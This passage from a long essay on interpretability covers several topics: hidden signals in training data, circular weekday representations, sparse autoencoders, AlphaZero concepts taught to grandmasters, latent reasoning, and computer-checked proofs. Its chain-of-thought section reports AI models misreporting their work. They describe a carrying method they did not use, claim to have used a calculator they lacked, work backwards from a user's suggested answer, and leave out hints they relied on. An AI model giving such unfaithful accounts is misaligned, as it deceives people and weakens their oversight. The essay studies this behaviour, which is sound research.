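| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these results are far beyond what chance would produce, but the effect is very small without a shared starting model. Some of the strongest transfers also came after so much training that the student had become worse at ordinary text. A shared starting point therefore helps a great deal but is not required. Separately trained models must share some accidental associations, perhaps because they learned from similar text.

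Tang and colleagues also found that the signal is simple in some models. They counted how often the teacher began its lists with each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. The new lists had no meaningful order and no connection to the question. They still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier experiments with larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the result may not hold for the systems people use every day.

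Where it does hold, the hidden signal is a set of slightly unusual frequencies, much like the weak cues in the photographs. Anyone with a spreadsheet could find these frequencies by comparing the lists with those of an ordinary model, but they would need the model itself to discover that the frequencies have anything to do with owls. Hadley and Gultepe report that when they ran such data through a model and calculated how it would change the activations, the result was correlated with the vector that had steered the teacher. They suggest using this method to check data for hidden signals before anyone trains a model on it.

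## Whether a network's internal concepts can be put into human terms

The circle of weekdays mentioned earlier is an ordinary idea in an unexpected form. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports finding it in the activations of several language models, with the days in calendar order.

A circle suits anything that repeats. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Friday is 4, so four days after Friday is 4 + 4 = 8. Dividing 8 by 7 leaves 1, which is Tuesday. If day d sits at the point

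(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)),

each day lies about 51.4 degrees further round than the last, and the circle takes care of the division. Friday is at 205.7 degrees. Four more steps make 411.4 degrees, and taking away a full turn of 360 leaves 51.4, where Tuesday is.

Engels and colleagues asked the models questions such as which day is two days from Monday, using all 49 combinations of a starting day and a gap of one to seven days. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29, compared with about seven expected from guessing. To test whether the models used the circle, the researchers replaced the starting day's point on it with another day's point and set the rest of the activations at that place to their average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the whole layer from a question about the other day. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, also has the circle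 but got only eight questions right, so a model can represent the days in a circle and still be unable to calculate with them.

### A circle that does not do the sum

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition, rather than by moving round this circle like the hand of a clock. Asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and its later layers turn 14 into February.

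The evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's activations from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem. The model then tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, for reasons that remain unclear. It never became more likely to name a month. Two questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 (both March), led to different numbers. Even when the model had answered the original question wrong, the copied activations often produced the right sum. For example, when asked which month comes twenty months after October, the model correctly reached 30 but converted it to the wrong month.

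The model uses the same procedure for weekdays and hours. Just 28 units in one layer, about 0.2% of the units of that kind, do much of the adding. They represent a number by its position on several circles at once, with 2, 5, 10 or more places. For 6 + 8 the calculation looks like this:

| Circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 places | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 places | 1 | 3 | 4 |
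| 10 places | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 places | 6 | 8 | 14 |

14 falls at the same point as 4 and 24 on the smaller circles, but at a different point on the circle of 20. So the model uses circles to add, but their sizes suit decimal numbers and are unrelated to weeks or years.

This is compatible with what Engels and colleagues found. The circle of seven represents the day named in the question, so changing it changes what goes into the sum. A circle for the answer appears only several layers after the addition. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and others may work differently. The representation was easy to read, but the first explanation that came to mind was partly wrong. People could also understand the better explanation, but finding it took careful experiments.

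Later evidence has cast doubt on another part of the original account, the suggestion that the circle records time continuously, with late Monday lying partway to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues noticed that adding "very early" or "very late" moved a day's point towards the previous day or the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but found it was small, at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, compared with at least 44 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the points about as much.

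They then gave the model sentences that stopped just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and moved the activation for Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted time by about a minute. The researchers had also found a direction off the circle by comparing "late" with "early", and a push of the same size in that direction made the prediction nearly two hours earlier or about an hour later. So although the circle does contain information about the time of day, the model hardly uses it.

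Other tests also suggest that the stretches between days are empty. When a sentence was uncertain between two days ("usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"), the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the days. Gupta and colleagues also took tens of thousands of web page excerpts that ended in the name of a day, swapped in each of the other six days, and subtracted what all seven versions had in common. What remained formed seven separate clusters. Much like the point halfway between love and Gödel's theorem, the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday exists, but nobody has found the model using it to represent anything. Gupta and colleagues caution that days are separate to begin with, and that a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

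### Splitting activations into features

Researchers knew what to look for in the case of weekdays. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find features without that help. It is a small extra network that takes in the activations at one place in a model, turns them into a much longer list of feature strengths, and rebuilds the original activations from that list. If x is the list of activations, training adjusts two tables of weights, E and D, to make

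|x − D·ReLU(Ex)|² + λ × (number of active features)

as small as possible on average. E calculates a strength for every feature, and ReLU is the function described earlier that turns negative numbers into zero. D then rebuilds the activations by adding up one fixed pattern per feature, each multiplied by its strength. The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. (Researchers use a smoother penalty in practice, because a plain count gives training no slope to follow.)

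Penalizing the autoencoder for using many features at once should make the features readable. If it can use only a few dozen to rebuild the activations for a passage about a shipwreck, a feature for ships and another for disasters are useful. A person or another language model then reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and labels it.

The labels cover only the part of the activations that the autoencoder rebuilds. If it accounts for 90% of the squared length of x, the error is still about 32% as long as x (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). The error might be random variation, familiar features that the autoencoder handles badly, or something foreign, and we cannot tell which from the percentage. Lowering λ shrinks the error by letting more features be active together, but each feature is then likely to be harder to label.

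The features themselves can also be products of the method. Barez and colleagues list several known faults:

- Some features are dead, meaning that they are never active.
- Some are near copies of others.
- One feature may absorb part of another's work. A feature for words beginning with S might stay silent at "snake" because a feature for snakes already covers it.
- A feature may split into narrower ones.
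- Training the autoencoder again from a different random start can produce different features.

The last of these matters most here because a strange feature that appears in one run but not the next may come from the autoencoder rather than the model.

The weekday circle shows how the method can also hide structure. Specifying a position on a circle takes two numbers, but the autoencoder is penalized for every active feature. Engels and colleagues argue that it will therefore tend to learn many features spread around the circle, each active on its own, instead of two that are active together. Someone labelling these features one at a time could find each of them readable, as "Monday" or "Tuesday", and never learn that the days form a circle. The researchers found the circle by grouping features that pointed in similar directions and examining each group as a whole.

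A good label also doesn't show that the model uses the feature, as with the time of day on the weekday circle. Counting labels alone could overstate how much of a model's thinking people understand, because some readable features do almost nothing.

### Turning activations into words

A sparse autoencoder's features are labelled only after training, whereas the Natural Language Autoencoders that Pierucci and colleagues describe use language in the reconstruction itself. One part turns a list of activations, x, into a description in ordinary language, and another uses only that description to produce a reconstruction, x̂. The error |x − x̂|² measures how much the description leaves out.

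Scoring a description by how accurately the activations can be rebuilt from it is attractive because it replaces a judgment about whether a label sounds right with a number. But some error is unavoidable. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, each word can carry at most log₂ 30,000, or about 14.9 bits, so a 100-word description can carry at most about 1,490 bits. A list of 4,096 activations at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. Most of those bits may be predictable or irrelevant, and the part of the system that rebuilds the activations can learn what they usually look like. Still, the list could not be rebuilt exactly from a short description even if every concept in it were familiar, so the error doesn't measure how much of the activations is beyond human concepts.

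A small error can also mislead, because the descriptions only have to work for the part that rebuilds from them. They could drift away from ordinary English, as the messages of Lee, Cho and Kiela's agents did. A description might mention "a quiet harbour" because the rebuilding part has learned to treat that phrase as a signal for something unrelated to harbours. To check for this, a person could rewrite each description in different words with the same meaning. If the error then rose sharply, the information had been in the wording rather than in the meaning, and people reading the original would have missed it.

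Another useful test would be to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see whether it behaves as before. Squared error treats differences of the same size equally, but Gupta and colleagues found that two pushes of equal size can have very different effects on a model. A description might miss a tiny part of the activations that the answer depended on, or a large part that made no difference.

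Pierucci and colleagues explain that the Jacobian Lens identifies patterns of activity in a model that make particular words more likely later in the text. It does this using a Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. In July 2026, Gurnee and others gave the name J-space to the set of representations found this way, which are ready to be put into words. They compare it to a global workspace, which theories of the human mind describe as a limited store of information that many mental processes share and that a person can report.

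J-space takes up only part of a model's internal activity, so researchers can use it to ask how much of that activity has direct access to words. Activity outside J-space can still represent things humans understand. For example, early researchers found units that track the length of a line of text. Such a unit could determine where a line ends without making any particular word more likely, and everybody understands what a long line is. People also can't put into words much of what goes on in their own heads, such as the adjustments that keep a cyclist upright, but physicists can describe those adjustments from outside.

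Whether a representation can be put into words may also depend on the context. When Llama-3.1-8B answers the question about August, it doesn't need to write "14", but it wrote the number after Feucht and colleagues moved the same activations into an addition problem. This worked as a kind of translation, because the model would normally express the representation there. The approach could be worth trying with representations that no other method can explain, though it requires guessing in which context the model would express them.

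### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

All these methods face the difficulty that language models learned from human text. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays far better than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that it nevertheless developed representations closely matching many human chess concepts. This supports the view that good learners of the same subject converge on similar concepts.

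In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't already have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's activations, given by a list of numbers v.

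To decide where in the network to look, the researchers first took 17,184 positions and compared the network's activations for those from AlphaZero's games with its activations for those from grandmasters' games. In two of the later layers, the activations for AlphaZero's games spanned more independent directions than those for the human games. The positions themselves did not show this greater variety, so it must have come from how the network represented them.

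To find individual concepts, Schut and colleagues used the way AlphaZero plans. Before it moves, it explores a tree of possible continuations and settles on one. There should usually be a reason why it prefers that continuation to another. If zₜ⁺ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ for those after t moves of a worse one, the researchers searched for a v such that

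v · zₜ⁺ is higher than v · zₜ⁻ at every t,

where v · z means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Many lists would satisfy this, so they chose the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. For moves whose point is to avoid something, they reversed the comparison. They left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between those might have been arbitrary. They also compared the preferred line with worse ones that branched off later, to make it less likely that v mixed several concepts together.

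Nothing in this procedure requires anyone to know in advance what the concept is. It also produces a great many useless candidates. The researchers therefore applied two filters:

1. **Teachability.** They showed a second AI system examples of the candidate and measured whether it got better at playing such positions. A random direction would bring no improvement.
2. **Novelty.** They kept candidates that the directions found in AlphaZero's games could account for better than those found in human games.

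Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the first version of the study, that the teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest. Together, the tests would leave about 175 of 10,000 candidates.

In one of the resulting examples, White's queen and rooks stand ready to attack a weakened king. Most players would capture with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which eases the pressure and gives Black time to respond. According to Schut and colleagues, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They say such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying, and describe this one roughly as manoeuvres that span the board.

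They then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and then tried to solve more. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often after the teaching than before. Their comments also indicated that they understood and appreciated its plans.

This is the best evidence so far that people can learn something from inside a network that nobody had put there. The researchers located the concepts before anyone could describe them, then taught them to the players through examples, without a definition. The players could apply what they had learned to new positions, so they had gained more than a way to refer to a place in the network.

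The evidence is still thin, and Schut and colleagues call their human study preliminary and small. If teaching had no effect and each player was as likely to do worse as better the second time, all four would improve one time in sixteen. The players might also have improved without learning the concepts. After seeing several positions in which the obvious attack was wrong, a grandmaster could do better simply by distrusting obvious attacks. A comparison group that studied equally surprising moves with no concept in common would show how much of the gain came from this.

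It is also unclear how new the concepts were. Grandmasters may know a concept that never appears in their games, because they may have considered such a plan and rejected it. Schut and colleagues write that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break with traditional principles. They suspect that people learn early which ideas go with which positions, while AlphaZero has no such habits. If so, the grandmasters mostly learned when to use concepts they already had. That is valuable, and people may acquire most new concepts this way, but it is very different from learning a concept that human minds could not have formed.

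### What the teachability filter leaves out

The filter removed almost all the candidate concepts. Many of them probably arose by chance in the search, since some meaningless list of numbers can satisfy any comparison between a few lines of play. But the filter would also remove a real concept if learning it took more examples than the second system received, or required mastering other concepts first.

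Other concepts could never have entered the filter, because the method looks for single directions and something laid out like the weekday circle doesn't have one. Schut and colleagues accept that the method may miss concepts that the network represents in another way. The success of the teaching therefore shows that humans can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but it doesn't show what share of them humans can learn.

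Using a machine as the pupil does make the filter useful for studying what people can learn. If the researchers had kept only concepts that a person could follow, they would have excluded every concept beyond human minds from the start. With a machine pupil, a concept that machines can learn from examples but people cannot would have passed both filters and reached the grandmasters, and none of them would have improved on its positions.

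### New words for machine concepts

Examples worked in chess because champions are very good at seeing what a set of positions has in common. Schut and colleagues note that other subjects may require new language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for new language in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a problem of communication between them. In their view, people should coin words for human concepts they want to teach machines and for machine concepts they need to learn.

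A useful new word must be general enough to use often and specific enough to carry information. "Feature 31,407 at layer 12 when its strength exceeds 4.2" would be too specific, even if it picked out something important, and "pattern" would be too general.

In two demonstrations by Hewitt and colleagues, one new word controls the length of a language model's answers and another makes them more varied. These show that people can add a word to a model's vocabulary and get a reliable effect from it. But length and variety are already human concepts, so the demonstrations involve teaching machines and don't test the harder task of people learning a machine's concepts. A word for a machine concept would at first be little more than a name for a place in the network, and people could use it to steer the model without having the concept themselves.

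A word could still help people acquire a machine's concept. People who share a name for a puzzling pattern can compare examples, argue over borderline cases, and notice when they are using the word differently. Chess players have long done this with their own vocabulary. People may come to use a machine's concept in the same way, naming it before they understand it.

### What a failed translation would mean

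Researchers will sometimes find a structure that none of these methods can explain. Engels and colleagues had this problem after finding their circles. They had sorted GPT-2's features into 1,000 groups and ranked the groups by how likely each was to be a representation that needs more than one dimension. The circles for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. They had expected to find more groups they could interpret, and could not tell why they hadn't. They may have failed to understand some of the high-ranking groups. It may also be that most such representations have more than two dimensions, that the grouping was too crude to find them, or that there are few of them.

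Behind any failure of this kind lie three main possibilities. The structure may be noise, with no meaning to translate. The tool may be poor, so that a better one would reveal something familiar. Or people may lack the concept. The following tests would help to tell them apart:

| Test | If it is noise | If the tool is poor | If people lack the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search from another random start | It usually disappears | It may return or disappear | It returns |
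| Change it, and compare with random changes of the same size | No extra effect | Extra effect | Extra effect |
| Teach it by example to a second machine | No improvement | Improvement | Improvement |
| Try the tool on known concepts of similar difficulty | Could go either way | It fails | It succeeds |
| Teach it by example to people | No improvement | Quick improvement | Slow improvement or none |

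The first three tests mainly help rule out noise. They resemble the conditions for a candidate xeno-representation, but also require that another model can learn the structure. If that model can apply what it learned elsewhere, the structure contains something general. A quirk of one network might change that network's behaviour, as some of the accidents behind subliminal learning do, without teaching a differently built network anything.

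The fourth test is the easiest to neglect. Before researchers conclude anything from a tool's failure, they should test the tool on a concept they already know. They could train a network to use a rule they chose, such as the one about an even number of bright bands in a satellite image, and ask colleagues who have not heard the rule to recover it with the tool. If the colleagues can't, the tool's failure on an unknown structure is no evidence that the structure is foreign. Engels and colleagues ran a simple version of this check. They tried their method on artificial data that contained circles and similar shapes, and it found them.

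The comparison means little unless the planted rules are about as hard to learn as the unknown structure. The number of examples the machine pupil needs is a rough measure of difficulty, though machines and people may find different things hard.

The most informative result would come from the last test. Suppose that a structure appears in every search, affects the model's behaviour, and can be taught to a second machine with 200 examples. The tool has correctly translated planted rules of the same difficulty but produces no usable translation of this structure. Volunteers then study examples of both for weeks, and they master the planted rules but make no progress on the structure. Noise or a poor tool could not easily explain this result. The most likely explanation would be that people lack the concept and do not easily acquire it.

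If the volunteers eventually learned to sort new cases and explain their choices, the concept would be one that people had lacked but could learn. If they failed, the researchers could write out the second machine's procedure and have the volunteers carry it out on paper. Correct answers would show that people can follow the steps, but not that they understand them. To test whether the procedure's length was the obstacle, the researchers would have to find a shorter version and try teaching that. Even after repeated failures, a better lesson might still work, but each serious attempt that failed would make it slightly more reasonable to think that people cannot learn the concept.

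## Whether machines reach conclusions by steps people cannot follow

Someone can understand every concept in an argument and still be unable to follow it, just as a child who knows the rules of chess may not see why a player resigned. Following an argument can mean checking that each step is correct, knowing the overall method, or seeing why the method works.

Following a calculation can mean checking its steps, knowing its method, or understanding why the method works. To add 36 and 59 on paper, a child adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 1, 3 and 5 to get 9, which gives 95. Anyone can check the individual sums. The child knows the method if she can do the same with other numbers, and she understands why it works if she can explain that the carried 1 stands for ten. People often have one of these abilities without the others. A referee can check every line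 of a proof without working out where the argument is going, and a mathematician who has only heard a colleague outline the proof may know its method without having checked any steps.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does the same sum. They split its activations into features that people could label, then estimated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

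To add 36 and 59, the model uses two pathways at once. One estimates the size of the total, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds only the last digit. The model has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5, as children memorise their addition tables. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five is enough to pick out the right one. The model therefore reaches 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92, without carrying a digit.

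But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, but learned to add through a different process, so its description need not match how it adds.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in places that don't look like arithmetic. One is a table of astronomical measurements in which a period begins at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes, so it ends at minute 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so the year of volume 36 ends in 5, and the model writes 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the year became 1998, so the model uses the feature to work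 out the year.

People can therefore know the model's method and see why it works, even though nobody has checked every multiplication behind it. However, Lindsey and colleagues could not explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

Other models add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. A number's position around the coil repeats, as last digits do, while its position along the coil gives its size. Very small models trained only to add do carry. One layer adds the digits in each column, and the next works out which columns need an extra 1.

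In each of these cases, the method was unfamiliar or unexpected, but easy to understand once someone found it. But addition is about the easiest case to decode, because Lindsey's team could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plot where each feature was active. Nobody can lay out every possible legal dispute or medical history on such a grid, so the success with addition is weak evidence of how often people will be able to decode a model's judgments about them.

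### Reasoning without words

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two small numbers in a single pass through its layers. For a longer problem, a language model usually writes out its working, and each word becomes part of the input to the next pass. People can read this chain of thought. In latent reasoning, the model carries intermediate results forward as activations instead of words.

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) describe Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", a method that lets a language model reason without writing each step in words. Normally, a model uses the last list of activations it computes at each point in a text to give every word a probability. It then picks one word and starts the next pass from the list of numbers that stands for that word. With Coconut, the model skips the word and starts the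 next pass from the activations themselves. After a set number of these hidden steps, it goes back to writing.

Picking a word throws away information about the alternatives. Suppose that there are three possible next steps, and that each has its own direction in the activations, a, b or c. The directions are at right angles and one unit long. The list

h = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c

then holds all three options at once. To find out how much weight the second one has, a later layer can multiply h by b, number by number, and add up the results. The parts from a and c come to zero, which leaves 0.3. A model that had to write a word here would probably write the one for a, and the next pass would start from that word alone. (Ordinary models do not lose the other options completely, because later passes can still draw on activations from earlier in the text.)

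Hao and colleagues studied a model's hidden reasoning steps using logic puzzles full of invented words. To solve one, the model has to find a chain of statements, such as "Alex is a grimpus" and "every grimpus is a rorpus", that leads to the right category. The researchers interrupted the hidden steps and made the model continue in words, so that they could see the probabilities it assigned to different categories. In one puzzle, "lempus" was the most likely after the first hidden step, with a probability of 0.33. After the second, "rorpus" had a probability of 0.87, although it is reached through "grimpus" and not "lempus", so the model had not committed to the category with the highest probability after the first step. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which explores every branch one level deep before going further down any of them.

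However, a spread of probabilities is weak evidence of a search, because a model that had not yet worked out the answer would also spread its probabilities. The test results also give reason for doubt. All the models below started from GPT-2, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | School mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Writing out the working | 42.9 | 77.5 |
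| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's training schedule, with blank markers instead of hidden steps | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Coconut's training schedule, with nothing instead of hidden steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Coconut without the training schedule | 14.4 | 76.1 |

The training schedule begins with written solutions and removes the written steps one at a time. On the puzzles, models trained on this schedule without any hidden steps did almost as well as Coconut, so most of the gain there must have come from the schedule rather than from keeping several options open in one list of activations. Hidden steps did help in mathematics, where Coconut beat the versions without them by about ten percentage points. But Coconut still did worse than a model that wrote out its working, though that model used about three times as many tokens.

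The hidden steps that researchers have decoded look familiar. When Hao and colleagues translated a model's first hidden step on a mathematics problem into the nearest words, they often got intermediate results that help to solve it. For a problem about someone who runs three 60-metre sprints a day, three days a week, such results would include 180 metres a day and nine sprints a week.

This may be because the models learned from written solutions. Without them, when Coconut had to discover hidden steps itself, it did no better than answering immediately. But training only requires a hidden step to help the model predict the rest of the solution, not to preserve the content of the sentence it replaces, so the model could learn steps that no sentence would express. A model that learned to reason in activations only from rewards for right answers would be a much better place to look for reasoning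 unlike human reasoning.

Later research has made latent reasoning work better, mostly in small models. A 2025 method called CODI trains a model to match, at certain points, the activations of a teacher that writes out its working. At the scale of GPT-2, it roughly equalled written reasoning on school mathematics. Also in 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion weights that can run the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces each word. Hao and colleagues cite theoretical work by Zhu and others showing that, for some tasks, holding several lines of reasoning in one list of activations is more efficient than writing them out. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines the causal role of hidden steps in Coconut and CODI, using models of up to about four billion weights. So the evidence that people can decode latent reasoning comes from models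 far smaller than the leading ones, and from problems whose intermediate results the researchers already knew.

Reasoning is not foreign to people just because it happens without words. Hao and colleagues cite brain scans in which language areas are largely inactive during various reasoning tasks.

### How much written reasoning reveals

A chain of thought is only useful as evidence if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Lindsey's team compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with its internal activations. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, its activations matched the steps it wrote. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none and seems to have guessed. In another case, the user suggested an answer, and the model worked backwards from it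 to find an intermediate value that would produce it.

In the same year, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something important. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

These figures are low, but a model doesn't need to write anything down to copy an answer from a hint. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard for them without written steps. If a model has to multiply two long numbers, for example, it must write down the partial results to use them later. Researchers can check whether it uses a partial result by changing that result and seeing whether the final answer changes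 to match. Written reasoning should therefore be more trustworthy when the model depends on it than when the model could have reached its answer without it.

People may lose the ability to follow what models are doing by reading their chains of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning that it had become harder to tell what a model was doing from its chain of thought. Anthropic also warned that year against inferring what Claude Mythos 5 believed from its written reasoning. Barez and colleagues expect that the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, could widen as models grow.

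A model's chain of thought can be misleading even when people could follow the real steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added numbers, but its actual method can be explained in a few sentences. When written reasoning becomes unreliable, people lose the easiest way to find out how a model reached a conclusion. They have to examine its activations instead, and nobody has done that for most conclusions.

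### A proof too long to read

With most conclusions, people who cannot follow the reasoning also cannot be sure that it is right. In mathematics they sometimes can. The first major dispute about such a case began in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. (Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point do not count as neighbours.)

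The overall method is fairly easy to understand. It starts by supposing that some maps need five colours and taking one with the fewest countries. Four colours are then enough for any map with fewer countries. If our map had a country with three neighbours or fewer, we could remove it, colour the rest with four colours, and put it back in a colour that none of its neighbours has. Four colours would then be enough for the whole map, so it cannot contain such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries *reducible* if they can rule it out in this way.

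What remains is to find a list of reducible arrangements such that every map contains at least one of them. A map with V countries, where V is at least three, has at most 3V − 6 pairs of neighbours. Each pair counts once for each of its two countries, so the average country has at most

2(3V − 6) / V = 6 − 12/V

neighbours, which is less than six. Every map therefore has a country with five neighbours or fewer. Countries with four neighbours turn out to be reducible by a slightly longer argument. In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he had dealt with five as well, and it took eleven years for Percy Heawood to find the mistake.

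Appel and Haken replaced the case of five neighbours with nearly 2,000 larger arrangements. They argued that no map could avoid all of them, and a computer spent more than 1,000 hours showing that each was reducible. Nobody could read through those calculations. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four-colour theorem would require mathematicians to change their idea of proof, because their belief in it would rest partly on a computer experiment.

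Later work largely settled whether the theorem is true. In 1997, Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a computer could check from beginning to end. But every known proof still needs a computer to check a large number of cases. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt about it.

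People can follow the proof of the four-colour theorem in some senses but not in others. Mathematicians know the method, can check any of the 633 arrangements it covers, and can explain why ruling them all out proves the theorem. But they cannot explain why all of them are reducible, except by going through them. People have every concept the proof needs, so it is hard to follow because of its length, as is working out a language model's next token by hand.

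Some theorems have no short proof. Suppose we had a formula that took the length of any statement and gave a limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it had one. We could then settle whether a statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. But Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no procedure can settle this for all statements, so no such formula exists. Within any fixed system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some statements short enough to fit on a postcard have only immensely long proofs. Some of these proofs would be too long for any machine, but a machine could find others that people could never read through.

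### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs for a computer to check. The computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from a small set of rules. To see what this involves, write S(n) for the number after n, and take two rules for addition:

- a + 0 = a
- a + S(b) = S(a + b)

Since 2 is S(1) and 1 is S(0), a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 goes

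2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4.

Each step applies one of the two rules or replaces a number with its definition. A checker can confirm this by comparing symbols, without understanding what addition is for. Long proofs work the same way, except that they also use theorems the checker has already accepted.

A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in another. An AI system may make many errors while writing a proof, but the kernel will not accept them.

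People still need to check the definitions and assumptions behind a proof. Someone who accidentally defined prime numbers to include 1 could get a flawless proof of a theorem about the wrong numbers. The proof might also rest on an extra assumption. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), which covers ten earlier results from OpenAI, likewise separates what a certificate guarantees from what the reader must still check.

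A machine's written explanation of a proof may not match the proof that was checked. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. It published both a paper and a computer-checked proof written in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. Mathematicians who studied the paper to learn why the checked proof worked may therefore have been studying a different argument.

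Mathematicians already needed such checks before AI systems wrote proofs of this kind. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that in 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked people who work on computer checking to verify one of his proofs, because hardly anyone else knew the area well enough to check it. They confirmed the critical part after half a year. Scholze said the checking also taught him what made the argument succeed.

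### Seven hundred papers at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about three hours of computing on average, at the level of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. Many, but not all, of the proofs came with Lean versions.

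Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that none of the three had Lean proofs.

Others were very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague said that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, it "would have gone straight into the bin". More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already published an open letter about the companies' rush to solve problems. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked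 Out*, they worried that this rush could undermine the purpose of mathematics.

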